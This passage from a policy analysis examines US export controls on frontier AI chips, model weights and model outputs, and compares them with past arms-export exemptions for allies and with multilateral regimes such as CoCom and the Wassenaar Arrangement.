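The Trump administration sided with the critics. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it was rescinding the rule and told enforcement officials not to enforce it (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status."

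The formal repeal took another 18 months. Until then the text stayed in the printed regulations, and companies could not be sure which parts of it still applied. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed most of the rule, including ECCN 4E091, on November 19, 2026. The control list no longer has an entry for model weights. An American developer that wanted to give an ally a copy of a frontier model would now find no published tier, threshold or security standard for doing so.

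### Deals with governments

Instead of using tiers, the Trump administration has negotiated with governments one at a time. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (November 23, 2026) describes the latest agreement. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence," which an executive order made the official American term for AI.) Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. The deal requires security measures, including physical protection, remote-access controls and customer checks, and BIS is to monitor compliance.

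These numbers are far larger than the old cap of 49,900 chips, but the diffusion rule let approved companies exceed that cap. The American operators could have used universal approval, and QAI could have applied for national approval, which would have allowed it about 140,000 B200 chips or 84,000 GB300s by 2027. Commerce did not say which chips Qatar will get, so QAI's 100,000 could be more or less than the old rule would have permitted.

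The bigger change is how a country gets its allowance. Under the diffusion rule, any company could read the requirements and apply. Commerce presents the Qatar deal as a follow-up to a May 2025 economic agreement that was worth at least $1.2 trillion and included direct investment in the United States. A country with less to invest cannot tell from the announcement what it would have to offer.

Under a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, BIS reviews applications to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case. Previously, it presumed it would refuse them. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen out unauthorized remote users.

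### Rented chips and five new license requirements

A company that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them. In its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS reminded exporters that they need a license to supply these chips to a Chinese-headquartered company, even if its data center is outside China. But the same company could use a foreign cloud provider's chips over the internet without any being shipped to it.

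BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also repealed the diffusion rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Data centers networked to work as one count together toward this threshold. Online retailers and social media companies can still rent chips to run their recommendation systems.

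The requirement applies in allied countries too. If a Japanese cloud company buys chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, it needs an American license for the change of use. A data center that was already renting out that much has 90 days to get a license if it wants to continue. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier such arrangements open to challenge.

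The second part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens to downgrade the export control status of countries that tolerate evasion.

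BIS still sorts countries into tiers for chip exports, though it doesn't use that word. Most allies, including Poland, no longer need a license. The five named countries do, as do some others that needed one before 2025, and China and the other embargoed countries face the tightest limits. Removing the caps is a clear improvement for allied governments, but whether it is one for an allied company depends on where the company wants to build. Chips for an American company's data center in Malaysia need no license, provided the exporter reports them, but a British company building there has to apply for one. Under the diffusion rule, both companies could have sought the same universal approval.

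### Using a hosted model from abroad

Using a hosted model is different from renting chips. A hospital in Berlin that uses a hosted American model receives only answers, not weights or control of a chip. Unless those answers are subject to export controls, it is hard to say what the provider has exported.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. BIS had taken the same view in its advisory opinions on cloud software. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the government's export powers to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it was not yet law when the Commerce Department sent its June directive.

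Rozenshtein treats the House vote as a sign that current law does not reach remote use. The vote is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt. The Act would also affect hosted models less than its name implies, because it covers remote use only of controlled technology, and BIS has just taken model weights off the control list. Even with the Act in force, the Commerce Department would probably have to list models again or rely on controls aimed at particular users.

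Under the November rule on rented chips, BIS requires a license for the chips because of how the data center will use them, so it does not have to argue that logging in to them is an export.

### The legal basis of the June directive

The government did not publish the legal basis for cutting off Fable and Mythos. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the EAR, specifically BIS's power to send an "is informed" letter. BIS uses these letters to tell a single company that it now needs a license for a particular item, destination or kind of customer. The requirement takes effect immediately, without BIS having to publish a draft or invite comments, and it does not apply to the company's competitors. BIS had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

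Lutnick's warning to Anthropic about military intelligence users suggests he relied on the part of the EAR that restricts exports based on who might use them. Those restrictions can apply to items not on the control list, which would explain how Commerce could act against two models without reviving the diffusion rule.

Whether the directive was lawful depends partly on what it controlled. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

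- **The weights alone.** This fits the law best, because weights are technology in the ordinary sense. But it would not affect customers, who never receive them. It would affect Anthropic's employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, perhaps including some of the people needed to fix the flaw.
- **Dangerous outputs.** The EAR definition of "technology" covers information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helps someone build such a tool might therefore count.
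- **All foreign use.** This is how Anthropic described the directive. Since most answers are harmless, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous ones, so that only a complete ban would work.

The third argument is the weakest, because it depends on the disputed evidence about the jailbreak. Anthropic found that other models could do the same work, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. If the outputs were the danger, it is hard to see why only one company's customers should lose access to them.

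Legion has sued over its loss of access, and the court could examine the directive and settle the matter. But the government has since lifted the license requirement, and American courts often decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force. An agency may therefore rarely have to defend a control in court if it can impose it overnight and withdraw it within weeks.

The best argument for these letters is speed. If a model let strangers attack power grids, months of public comment would be far too slow. But a letter can override any promise of access made to an ally, and the ally may never see the reasons. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. Amodei had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived, arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favoritism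 and arbitrary decisions.

### When an answer is an export

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the rules on technical information already apply to a model's answers, even if nobody restricts the model. The ITAR definition of technical data does not depend on who or what produced the information. If a drawing of a radar antenna is controlled when an engineer makes it, an equally useful drawing from a model should be controlled too.

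The Law Reform Institute, whose work the article describes, tested whether models can produce such information. The institute and an expert who used to classify items for the State Department asked public models from four American developers straightforward questions about several categories of weapons and military equipment. Every model gave at least one answer that the expert thought the ITAR would probably cover. The testers used no jailbreaks, so a determined user could presumably get more. They did not build anything to check that the answers were correct, and they kept the categories secret to avoid helping others repeat the test. The test shows that the legal problem is real, but it did not measure how much the answers would help a foreign weapons program.

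Both sets of rules exempt public information, and models learn mostly from public material, but Just Security gives three reasons why the exemption may not apply. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no one has published. The ITAR counts information as public only if it came out through certain channels, such as bookshops, libraries or university research, so not everything on the internet qualifies. And a private answer to one user is not a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

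If an answer is controlled, the exporter is probably the company that built the model and gave the user access. Civil penalties do not depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model. The company would also need to know the user's nationality and location, because the same answer might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, be a deemed export if a South African received it in the United States, and be illegal to give to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about both. It may also take a human expert hours to classify a single document.

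No company can do that for millions of conversations a day. Blocking every question about aerospace, advanced manufacturing or electronics would make a model useless to many honest customers. Just Security therefore recommends that regulators focus on the most dangerous subjects, accept that no filter is perfect, and consider whether foreign models can already give the same answers.

Companies have a more practical option for their own staff, the technology control plan. Universities and defense contractors already use these plans to screen employees, record who sees what and limit access to sensitive systems. An AI company could use one for its unreleased models. Such a plan might have met the government's concerns about Anthropic's foreign employees in June without shutting those employees out altogether.

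Allies may need approval from two US departments, one for access to a model and another for its outputs. Suppose the Commerce Department approved a Norwegian shipyard to use a restricted model, and an engineer there asked it how to repair a naval radar. The answer could be technical data under the ITAR. In that case the shipyard would also need the State Department's permission to receive it, because Commerce can't waive State's rules.

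## How have arms-export exemptions for allies worked?

The United States has exempted close allies from arms export licenses three times. Canada's exemption dates from 1954. Britain and Australia received exemptions through treaties signed in 2007, then a broader exemption in 2024 under AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States. Canada had to copy American export rules to recover its exemption after Washington cut it back, and Britain and Australia had to do the same to qualify in 2024. Each time, Washington kept a list of items that still needed a license, so an ally that worked mainly on listed items gained little.

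| | Canada | 2007 treaties | AUKUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1954; narrowed in 1999, mostly restored in 2001 | Britain 2012, Australia 2013 | Since September 2024 |
| Who can receive items | Canadian governments and registered persons | Vetted members of an "approved community" | Government departments and vetted "authorized users" |
| Permitted purpose | Use in Canada by those recipients | Agreed government uses only | Not restricted to government uses |
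| Retransfer | Needs US approval, even within Canada | Free within the community for agreed uses | Free among eligible parties in the three countries |

### The ordinary license

An American company that wants to sell a radar part to a British company first registers with the State Department and checks whether the part is on the US Munitions List, which covers the items controlled under the ITAR. If it is, the company applies for a license. Officials weigh foreign policy, human rights and national security, and may consult the Defense Department. The State Department must notify Congress of the largest sales before it issues a license. For NATO members and close allies such as Australia, this requirement applies to sales above $25 million in major equipment or $100 million in other military articles and services.

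A British company needs approval to retransfer an ITAR-controlled part, even if the part has become a tiny component of a British product. The EAR does not control some foreign products with little American content, but the ITAR has no minimum threshold for such content. *The trojan submarine* (Esau, 2024) describes how this "ITAR taint" gives foreign companies a reason to avoid American parts.

The State Department also checks on buyers through its Blue Lantern program. Embassy staff may confirm that a buyer is genuine before the department grants a license or, after delivery, that the goods are where they should be. The Defense Department runs a similar program, Golden Sentry, for arms the US government sells directly to other governments. Esau notes that neither Britain nor Australia has an equivalent. An exemption also makes American checks harder, because it removes the license application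 that would usually prompt a check.

Before the AUKUS exemption, the State Department received about 23,000 license applications a year from all exporters and took just under 40 days on average to process them. Applications for Britain and Australia generally moved faster. About 3,800 licenses a year were for Australia. But more than 90% of American arms exports to Australia went through government-to-government sales, which need no ITAR license. The exemptions mainly help companies that exchange parts, drawings and advice with each other.

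### Canada loses and recovers its exemption

Under the Canadian exemption, an American company can export many unclassified defense items to Canada without a U.S. license. GAO's *Defense Trade* (2002), a review by Congress's auditors, traces the arrangement to the two countries' shared defense of North America and their long, unfortified border. But Canada did not control everything that the United States did, so radiation-hardened circuits and equipment for designing and testing nuclear weapons, for example, could leave Canada without a Canadian license.

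American officials identified 19 criminal investigations and seizures connected with the exemption. Three involved diversions to China, Iran and Pakistan, and the rest were attempted diversions or technical violations. In one case, a major American defense company sent communications equipment to its Canadian facility and then on to Pakistan without approval. In another, investigators accused an Iranian intelligence group of setting up a Canadian company to acquire parts for Hawk missiles. Exporters also disclosed 23 cases in which they had misused the exemption.

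The State Department narrowed the exemption on April 12, 1999, with immediate effect. Its *Amendments to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1999) explained that without licenses, officials had no documents with which to review important transactions or trace violations. Exporters now needed licenses for items including firearms, military aircraft, satellites and submersible vessels, and for anything on the control list of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among governments to limit the spread of missiles. The exemption no longer covered defense services or items for use by anyone who was not a Canadian citizen.

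The Government of Canada's *Key events that shaped the Controlled Goods Program* overstates the change when it says that Washington "unilaterally revoked" the exemption. Other unclassified equipment could still cross the border without a license, and the American notice said the department was consulting Canada. Canada had too much trade at stake to accept the narrower exemption, and in October 1999 the two governments agreed in principle that Canada would tighten its controls and the United States would widen the exemption again.

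Canada first aligned its export control list with the US Munitions List. In October 2000, a new law gave a Canadian minister power to regulate domestic access to controlled goods. In April 2001, Canada began registering the companies and people who could handle these goods, and required them to get American approval before passing on American items. The wider exemption took effect on May 30, 2001, but still excluded missile technology and some other items.

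The two governments took another decade to settle who in Canada could handle the goods. American rules barred some Canadians who were also citizens of countries such as Iran, while Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people from discrimination based on nationality. Employees who lost access filed human rights complaints against their employers. The governments resolved the dispute in August 2011, after a new American rule allowed companies to share items with dual nationals under set conditions. An AI regime that vetted individual users by nationality could put allied employers in the same position.

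### Who checks when there is no license?

GAO found that under an exemption, the exporter judges a transaction instead of the State Department, and that exporters disagreed about what the rules meant. Even the department gave inconsistent answers. It twice told customs officers that one company's smokeless ammunition powder qualified for the exemption, then decided that the powder was missile technology and needed a license. It also wrongly refused to let a company temporarily import target aircraft for NATO training. The company canceled its plans, and the remaining exercises were canceled as a result.

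Customs inspectors had little chance of catching violations. They examined less than 1% of exports, and only about 400 of some 7,500 inspectors worked on export enforcement. One port had a single full-time export inspector, and nobody checked exports when that person was off duty. Prosecutors also struggled because they had to prove criminal intent and often lacked the shipping documents. The 19 known cases are therefore a poor guide to how many diversions went unnoticed.

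The provider of a hosted AI model can record every request, so investigators need not depend on a shipping form. Someone would still have to read the records and recognize a violation. A supplier that handed over the model's weights would have no such records.

### Two treaties that companies rarely used

Britain and Australia had wanted an exemption like Canada's since the 1990s. The Clinton administration proposed extending license exemptions to other close allies, but in 2000 Congress required any newly exempted country to sign a binding agreement and adopt export controls "at least comparable" to American ones. The George W. Bush administration tried again, met resistance in Congress and negotiated narrower exemptions by treaty instead.

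The British treaty, signed in June 2007, lets companies and government bodies exchange some defense items without a license if all of them belong to an approved community. According to the UK Government's *United Kingdom / United States of America Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2020), both the facilities and their personnel need approval in advance. The exporter must also confirm that the item is eligible and carries the required marking, and that the purpose is one the governments have agreed on. The Australian treaty, signed that September, works in much the same way.

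The purpose requirement caused much of the trouble. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Trade Cooperation PIR* (2016) explains that the treaty covers items whose end user is the Australian or US government. A company that planned to sell the same component to a third country still needed a license for those sales, so it had to run two compliance systems. Esau reports that companies with international supply chains found the treaties unattractive for this reason.

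The treaties also lost some of their value after they took effect, the British one in 2012 and the Australian one in May 2013. The Obama administration then moved many less sensitive items from State Department to Commerce Department control, as part of reforms that cut license requests for Britain by two-thirds and for Australia by half. The treaties no longer covered the items that had moved, and they had always excluded some of the most sensitive items.

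None of the three countries required companies to report how often they used the treaties, so the evidence of neglect comes mostly from industry. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Post-implementation Review* is more favorable, noting that Australian membership had been "steadily increasing" since 2013, though companies could join and still rarely trade under the treaty. According to Airforce Technology, Australian companies used their treaty more than British companies used theirs, so Australia later had more vetted members to move into the AUKUS scheme.

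Esau adds that Washington gave Britain and Australia only limited relief because they had been unwilling to align their rules fully with the ITAR. In 2022 the State Department tried a different approach, a general license for transferring unclassified American items within and between Australia, Britain and Canada. Companies welcomed it, but it left out missile technology and most technical data.

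### How Britain and Australia qualified for AUKUS

AUKUS began in September 2021 as a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its second part, Pillar II, covers joint work on other military technology, including AI. Supporters of export reform argued that this work would fail if engineers had to wait for licenses.

Some Republicans in Congress wanted to exempt Britain and Australia almost unconditionally. They pointed out that Washington already shared secret intelligence with both, and Senator James Risch noted that the publicly reported Chinese thefts had been from the United States. The Biden administration and leading Democrats wanted both allies to tighten their laws first. They cited a former US Marine pilot in Australia who was accused of training Chinese military pilots and whose extradition had run into legal difficulties.

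The second group largely won. In December 2023, Congress ordered an exemption for each ally once the president certified that its export controls were comparable to American ones. Greenwalt and Corben, in *AUKUS enablers*, list the tests Congress chose. An ally had to:

- require American approval before anyone sent American items on to a third country;
- get binding commitments from end users about use and retransfer;
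- keep a watchlist and share trade records with American investigators;
- control the items that the exemption would cover, including unclassified information given to foreigners;
- punish violations.

Deemed exports were the hardest part, because neither ally controlled them as the United States did. Australia passed a law to do so in 2024, and Australian academics objected that universities would have to monitor staff and students on an unprecedented scale. Britain changed less, but began requiring companies to get government approval before releasing ITAR-controlled material to a foreign entity, even within Britain. It also made ITAR-controlled technical data "protected information" under its National Security Act, which made leaks easier to prosecute.

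The State Department let the first deadline pass in April 2024 without certifying either country. It certified both on August 15, and the exemption took effect on September 1. Greenwalt and Corben complain that "comparable" had come to mean nearly identical, although the statute allows different rules with the same effect. They may be right about the wording, but an ally couldn't have relied on that argument, because in practice the State Department decided which rules were comparable.

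An ally that wanted to qualify for frontier AI this way would have trouble finding American rules to copy. The Commerce Department has deleted its entry for model weights, and the White House has not published its framework for reviewing models.

### Using the AUKUS exemption

If the American radar company wants to send its antenna drawing to a company in Adelaide, it must check several things under the current rule, in the eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*.

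The transfer must be to or within the territory of the three countries. The State Department refused requests to include Canada or extend the exemption to allied bases elsewhere. In December 2025, however, it added a separate exemption that lets contractors move American items abroad to support the three countries' deployed forces.

The American company qualifies if it is registered with the State Department and eligible for licenses. The Adelaide company must be an authorized user. To become one, it signs terms and conditions, and its own government vets it before the American government makes its own checks. British and Australian national government departments qualify automatically. The exemption does not apply if anyone else in the transaction is ineligible, such as an unlisted subcontractor.

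The drawing must not concern anything on the Excluded Technology List. It includes technology for large missiles and rockets, some classified equipment, certain technical data on submersible vessels and some anti-tamper technology, which stops people who capture equipment from learning how it works. Other classified items can move under the exemption, subject to the usual security rules. The State Department has promised to review the list every year for the first five years. Britain and Australia keep their own lists, which do not match the American one exactly.

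The rule excludes sales whose value is high enough that the State Department must notify Congress. Congress abolished that requirement for AUKUS transfers in its defense act for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026). But the printed regulation still had the value limit in June.

The general ITAR rules still require the exporter to record the transfer and tell the recipient, in a standard statement, where the item may go. Unlike the British treaty, the exemption adds no special marking requirement. It also waives the certificate, normally required for the most sensitive equipment, in which the recipient promises not to pass the item on.

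The Adelaide company can then share the drawing with another authorized user in Sydney or Manchester. It needs American permission to send the drawing to Japan. The same applies to an antenna it builds from the drawing, because anything made from technical data received under the exemption stays under American control. The State Department refused one commenter's request to let the three countries approve transfers to NATO and other close intelligence partners themselves.

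The rules on services go further. An American company that gives Australia classified advice about certain military electronics needs a license even if it works only from Australian information, because the State Department wants to control American expertise as well as equipment. A company hosting an American model that analyzed secret Australian radar data might also need a license, if regulators treated the model's answers as a service from the company.

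### Did licensing get easier?

By December 2025, more than 700 British and Australian entities had become authorized users. The State Department's final rule, published in the Federal Register that month, also reported that the excluded list would have kept about 18% of license requests for the two countries out of the exemption, based on a three-month check. The department processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, within the statutory limits of 30 days for projects under government agreements and 45 days for others.

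Decisions for Britain and Australia probably did get faster, but by less than the difference between 16.6 days and the earlier average of nearly 40. The earlier average covers every country, and these two allies were already getting faster decisions. The department gave no average for the two of them before the change.

Some of the other 82% of requests will also have failed to qualify, because they involved companies that were not authorized users or did not meet another condition. But the 18% figure roughly agrees with a forecast that Greenwalt and Corben cited in 2024, that the reforms would free about 70% of US-Australian defense trade by volume and 80% by value from licensing. The forecast presumably covers only trade that needs a license, since most American arms reach Australia through government sales that do not.

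Companies have been slow to rely on the exemption. On February 18, 2026, senior American and Australian officials exchanged letters encouraging companies to use exemptions where they could instead of applying for licenses by default. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026), a fact sheet written jointly with the Pentagon, stresses that the letters changed no laws. A company may well prefer to wait for a license, because it then has a document showing that the government approved the transfer. If the company misreads an exemption, it has committed a violation. Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*, reports that companies still fear harsh penalties for minor mistakes.

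Critics have focused on the list of technologies excluded from the exemption. Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025) reported that industry groups wanted the State Department to remove items from the list. Corben told the publication that the controls could determine whether an Australian technician was even allowed to look at a technology. In their 2024 study, he and Greenwalt had warned of a free-trade zone that was "AUKUS by country, but not by technology." The list covered some of the technologies the partnership existed to develop, so companies could trade established equipment freely but had to wait for licenses for the newest projects.

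Esau thinks such critics exaggerate what any ITAR exemption could do. Most advances in AI come from commercial companies, and the ITAR doesn't control most commercial AI. The exemption also leaves in place secrecy rules, procurement law and the Pentagon's own reviews of what it will disclose to foreigners, any of which can block a joint project. Sofi cites the Genesis Mission as an example from AI. It gives companies a route to the US Energy Department's supercomputers for AI research. The department announced agreements with 24 organizations under the program in December 2025. All 24 were American, and AUKUS partners had no comparable route.

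Both criticisms can be true. Exempting a higher share of trade will not help an ally much if the list excludes the technology the ally most wants, and shortening the list will not help if that technology was never under the ITAR.

### The F-22 and the F-35

An exemption covers routine trade, but Washington decides separately whether allies can have its most advanced weapons. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* suggests that the United States might treat Australia as a privileged customer for AI, as it did with the F-35 combat aircraft, or refuse to share, as it did with the F-22.

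In the late 1990s, Congress barred exports of the F-22 through a provision in the annual defense spending act, and it renewed the ban each year. The ban applied to every foreign government, including close allies. Japan wanted the F-22 but could not buy it, and chose the F-35 in 2011. The ban protected the F-22's stealth technology, but it also ruled out foreign orders that might have kept production going. Fewer than 200 aircraft were built, and the last left the factory in 2012.

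The F-35, by contrast, was an international program from early on, with three levels of partnership that depended mainly on how much each country paid toward development. Britain, the only Level 1 partner, contributed about $2 billion. At Level 2, Italy contributed about $1 billion and the Netherlands about $800 million. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey joined at Level 3 for much less. Higher-level partners had more influence over the design and more staff in the program office. Partners at every level could buy the aircraft and compete for work on it.

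Even Level 1 did not include the F-35's source code, the human-readable version of its software. Britain wanted enough access to maintain and upgrade its aircraft without depending on the United States. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Paul Drayson, told a Senate committee that Britain might not buy the F-35 without that access. That May, President Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain its aircraft independently, and Britain stayed in the program. But in 2009 an American program official said that no partner would receive the source code. Britain and Australia instead prepare their own mission data, which helps the aircraft recognize threats, at a shared laboratory on an American air base in Florida.

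In July 2019, the United States announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 program, days after Turkey began receiving S-400 air defense missiles from Russia. US officials feared that operating the two systems together would help Russia learn how to detect the F-35. Turkey had planned to buy about 100 of the jets, and its factories made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. Aircraft already built for Turkey stayed in the United States, and the program took years to find other suppliers for the Turkish parts. Turkey lost access because it bought from a rival, even though it had not leaked anything. An ally that ran American AI alongside Chinese equipment could face a similar choice.

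### Is source code like model weights?

A country that flies the F-35 has the software in a form that runs but is hard to read or alter. With the source code, its engineers could see how the software works, change it and add their own weapons. Model weights are also hard to read, since nobody can tell why a model gave a certain answer by reading billions of numbers. But whoever holds the weights can change the model by training it further, so an ally with a copy would have much of the independence that Britain sought, even without source code.

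The comparison also fails because someone who stole the F-35's source code would still have no aircraft, while someone who stole a model's weights would need only chips to run the model. An F-35 also needs American spare parts and software updates, so Washington keeps some influence over a country that already owns one. A copied model needs no spare parts, although it will fall behind newer models. Washington therefore has more reason to withhold weights than it had to withhold the F-35's source code, which it refused to share even with the partner that paid the most.

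Britain and Australia can update their mission data at the Florida laboratory without seeing the source code, but they depend on continued access to an American base. This arrangement is probably a better guide to what an ally could get with frontier AI, where the equivalent would be fine-tuning a model on the provider's servers.

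## How have many-nation export control agreements worked?

The arms exemptions let allies buy American goods more easily. Export control agreements among many nations have aimed instead to stop rivals from buying from one supplier what another has refused to sell. Under CoCom, the Cold War committee of Western suppliers, any member could block another's sale. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives members no such veto. Neither body gave its members a right to buy anything. Two American license exceptions come closer to granting that right, and one of them rewards countries for matching American controls.

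### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris on January 1, 1950. By 1953 it had 15 members: the United States, Canada, Japan and 12 European countries, including Turkey. It had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing.

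At first, American aid held the committee together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. Under a 1951 law, it threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to communist states, but it never did so. By 1955, Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the American aid.

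CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear items and one for industrial goods with military uses. The industrial list caused most of the arguments. Members could sell some items on it to communist countries in limited quantities, and others if they monitored how the buyer used them. They agreed not to sell the rest to those countries without an exception.

Every week, members met to consider requests for exceptions. Approval had to be unanimous, so a single objection could stop a French company's sale to Poland. Members rarely objected. In 1977, they rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. But American exporters also filed 419 of the requests, because they led the world in computers and had more to sell.

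Delay caused more resentment than refusal. Members were supposed to decide within 18 days, with an automatic two-week extension, and the United States broke this rule more than anyone else. Some allies suspected that it was holding up their sales to help American companies. The United States also required its own license when a foreign company resold certain American products, a control that no other member imposed.

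A CoCom member could avoid the veto by not submitting a sale for approval. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes an American company that applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then supported the sale because France was already supplying similar machines. France had never asked CoCom for permission, and CoCom rejected the American request on the grounds that France had never admitted to supplying such machines.

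Allies that want American AI have asked for a share of American exports. A committee like CoCom would do little for them, because it would give them a veto over those exports instead.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The most famous breach of CoCom's rules began with a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy submariner. The Soviet Union learned from the ring that the Americans could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. In 1980 a Soviet trade organization approached a small Japanese trading firm for machine tools that could make quieter propellers, and the firm brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba.

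The Soviets ordered four milling machines for $17.4 million. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each was two stories high, weighed over 220 metric tons and could cut along nine axes at once. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers and software to run them.

CoCom prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes to the Soviet Union. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that its machines had two axes and would go to a civilian site in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for simpler machines. Both governments approved the exports, and the machines went to a shipyard. Kongsberg employees restored the machines' full capabilities there, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four five-axis machines for $10.7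 million, describing them as drilling machines.

Accounts differ on how the secret came out. A trading company employee may have written to CoCom after failing to blackmail his colleagues, or the Pentagon may have worked it out from several clues. The story became public in 1987. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. A Tokyo court later convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the original sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that the deadline for charging anyone with selling the machines had passed.

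Nobody knows how much harm the sales did. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Toshiba said that the Soviets already had French equipment for the same work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba: Soviets Already Had Technology*.

CoCom had no chance to veto the sales, because both companies lied to their own governments and nobody brought the sales to the committee. At the time, Norway had six officials overseeing export licenses and Japan had 34 inspectors for CoCom rules, while the American licensing office had 488 people. Any group of countries that shared frontier AI freely would depend in the same way on its weakest licensing office.

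### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom disbanded on March 31, 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Clinton administration wanted a broader replacement that could include the countries CoCom had been set up against. This became the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members adopted its founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), in July 1996. It now has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, Ukraine, India and most of Europe, but not China.

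The members agree to control everything on two shared lists, a munitions list and a dual-use list. They revise the lists each December, and all of them must agree to any change. But each government makes its own licensing decisions.

Suppose Germany refuses to sell a sensitive laser to a company in a nonmember country. Germany reports the refusal to the other members, but Italy may still sell the company the same laser. If Italy does so within three years of the refusal, it must tell the other members within 60 days. They can't block the sale, though having to report it might embarrass Italy.

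The founding text also uses the word "tier," but applies it to goods. Members report refusals to export ordinary dual-use goods in batches twice a year, and report refusals for sensitive goods one by one. They promise "extreme vigilance" over the most sensitive goods.

The Wassenaar Arrangement helps its members coordinate export refusals, but it doesn't entitle any country to access. The United States can refuse to sell Russia any item on the control lists, even though both are members. Members have to report a refusal only when it is to a nonmember, so if AI models were on the dual-use list, the United States could refuse one to France without notifying the group.

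### Intrusion software

In December 2013, Wassenaar's members added hacking tools to the dual-use list. They wanted to control the trade in spyware, but the wording also covered tools that defenders use.

The new entries concerned "intrusion software," which gets past a device's defenses to take data or run an outsider's instructions. Members listed the systems and software for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. A company that tests a bank's defenses by breaking in with the bank's permission needs much the same things.

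BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) set out how the United States would apply the listing. The draft required a license for every destination except Canada and withdrew most of the usual license exceptions. BIS said the draft would cover tools for testing networks and unpublished research on vulnerabilities.

The draft also had tiers. BIS would look favorably on applications to supply American companies' offices in most countries, commercial partners in a group of favored countries, and the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. By default, it would refuse applications to export tools that exploited "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about. Even favored recipients, except Canadians, would need a license, and BIS could ask to see the source code.

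Cybersecurity defenders objected almost immediately. Google (2015) wanted to share information about intrusion software with its engineers wherever they were. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the language overbroad and vague, and thought it would damage American cyber-defense companies. The industry also worried about antivirus programs that update themselves, according to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). BIS published answers to 32 common questions, and those answers provoked more objections.

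Supporters of the rule thought critics had misread it. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) argued that the controls restricted spyware and left people free to research, develop and sell exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw. But EFF (2015), an American digital rights group, pointed out that the US draft went much further than Britain's rules for the same listing. Some of the problems therefore came from how the US wrote its rule, not from the Wassenaar agreement itself.

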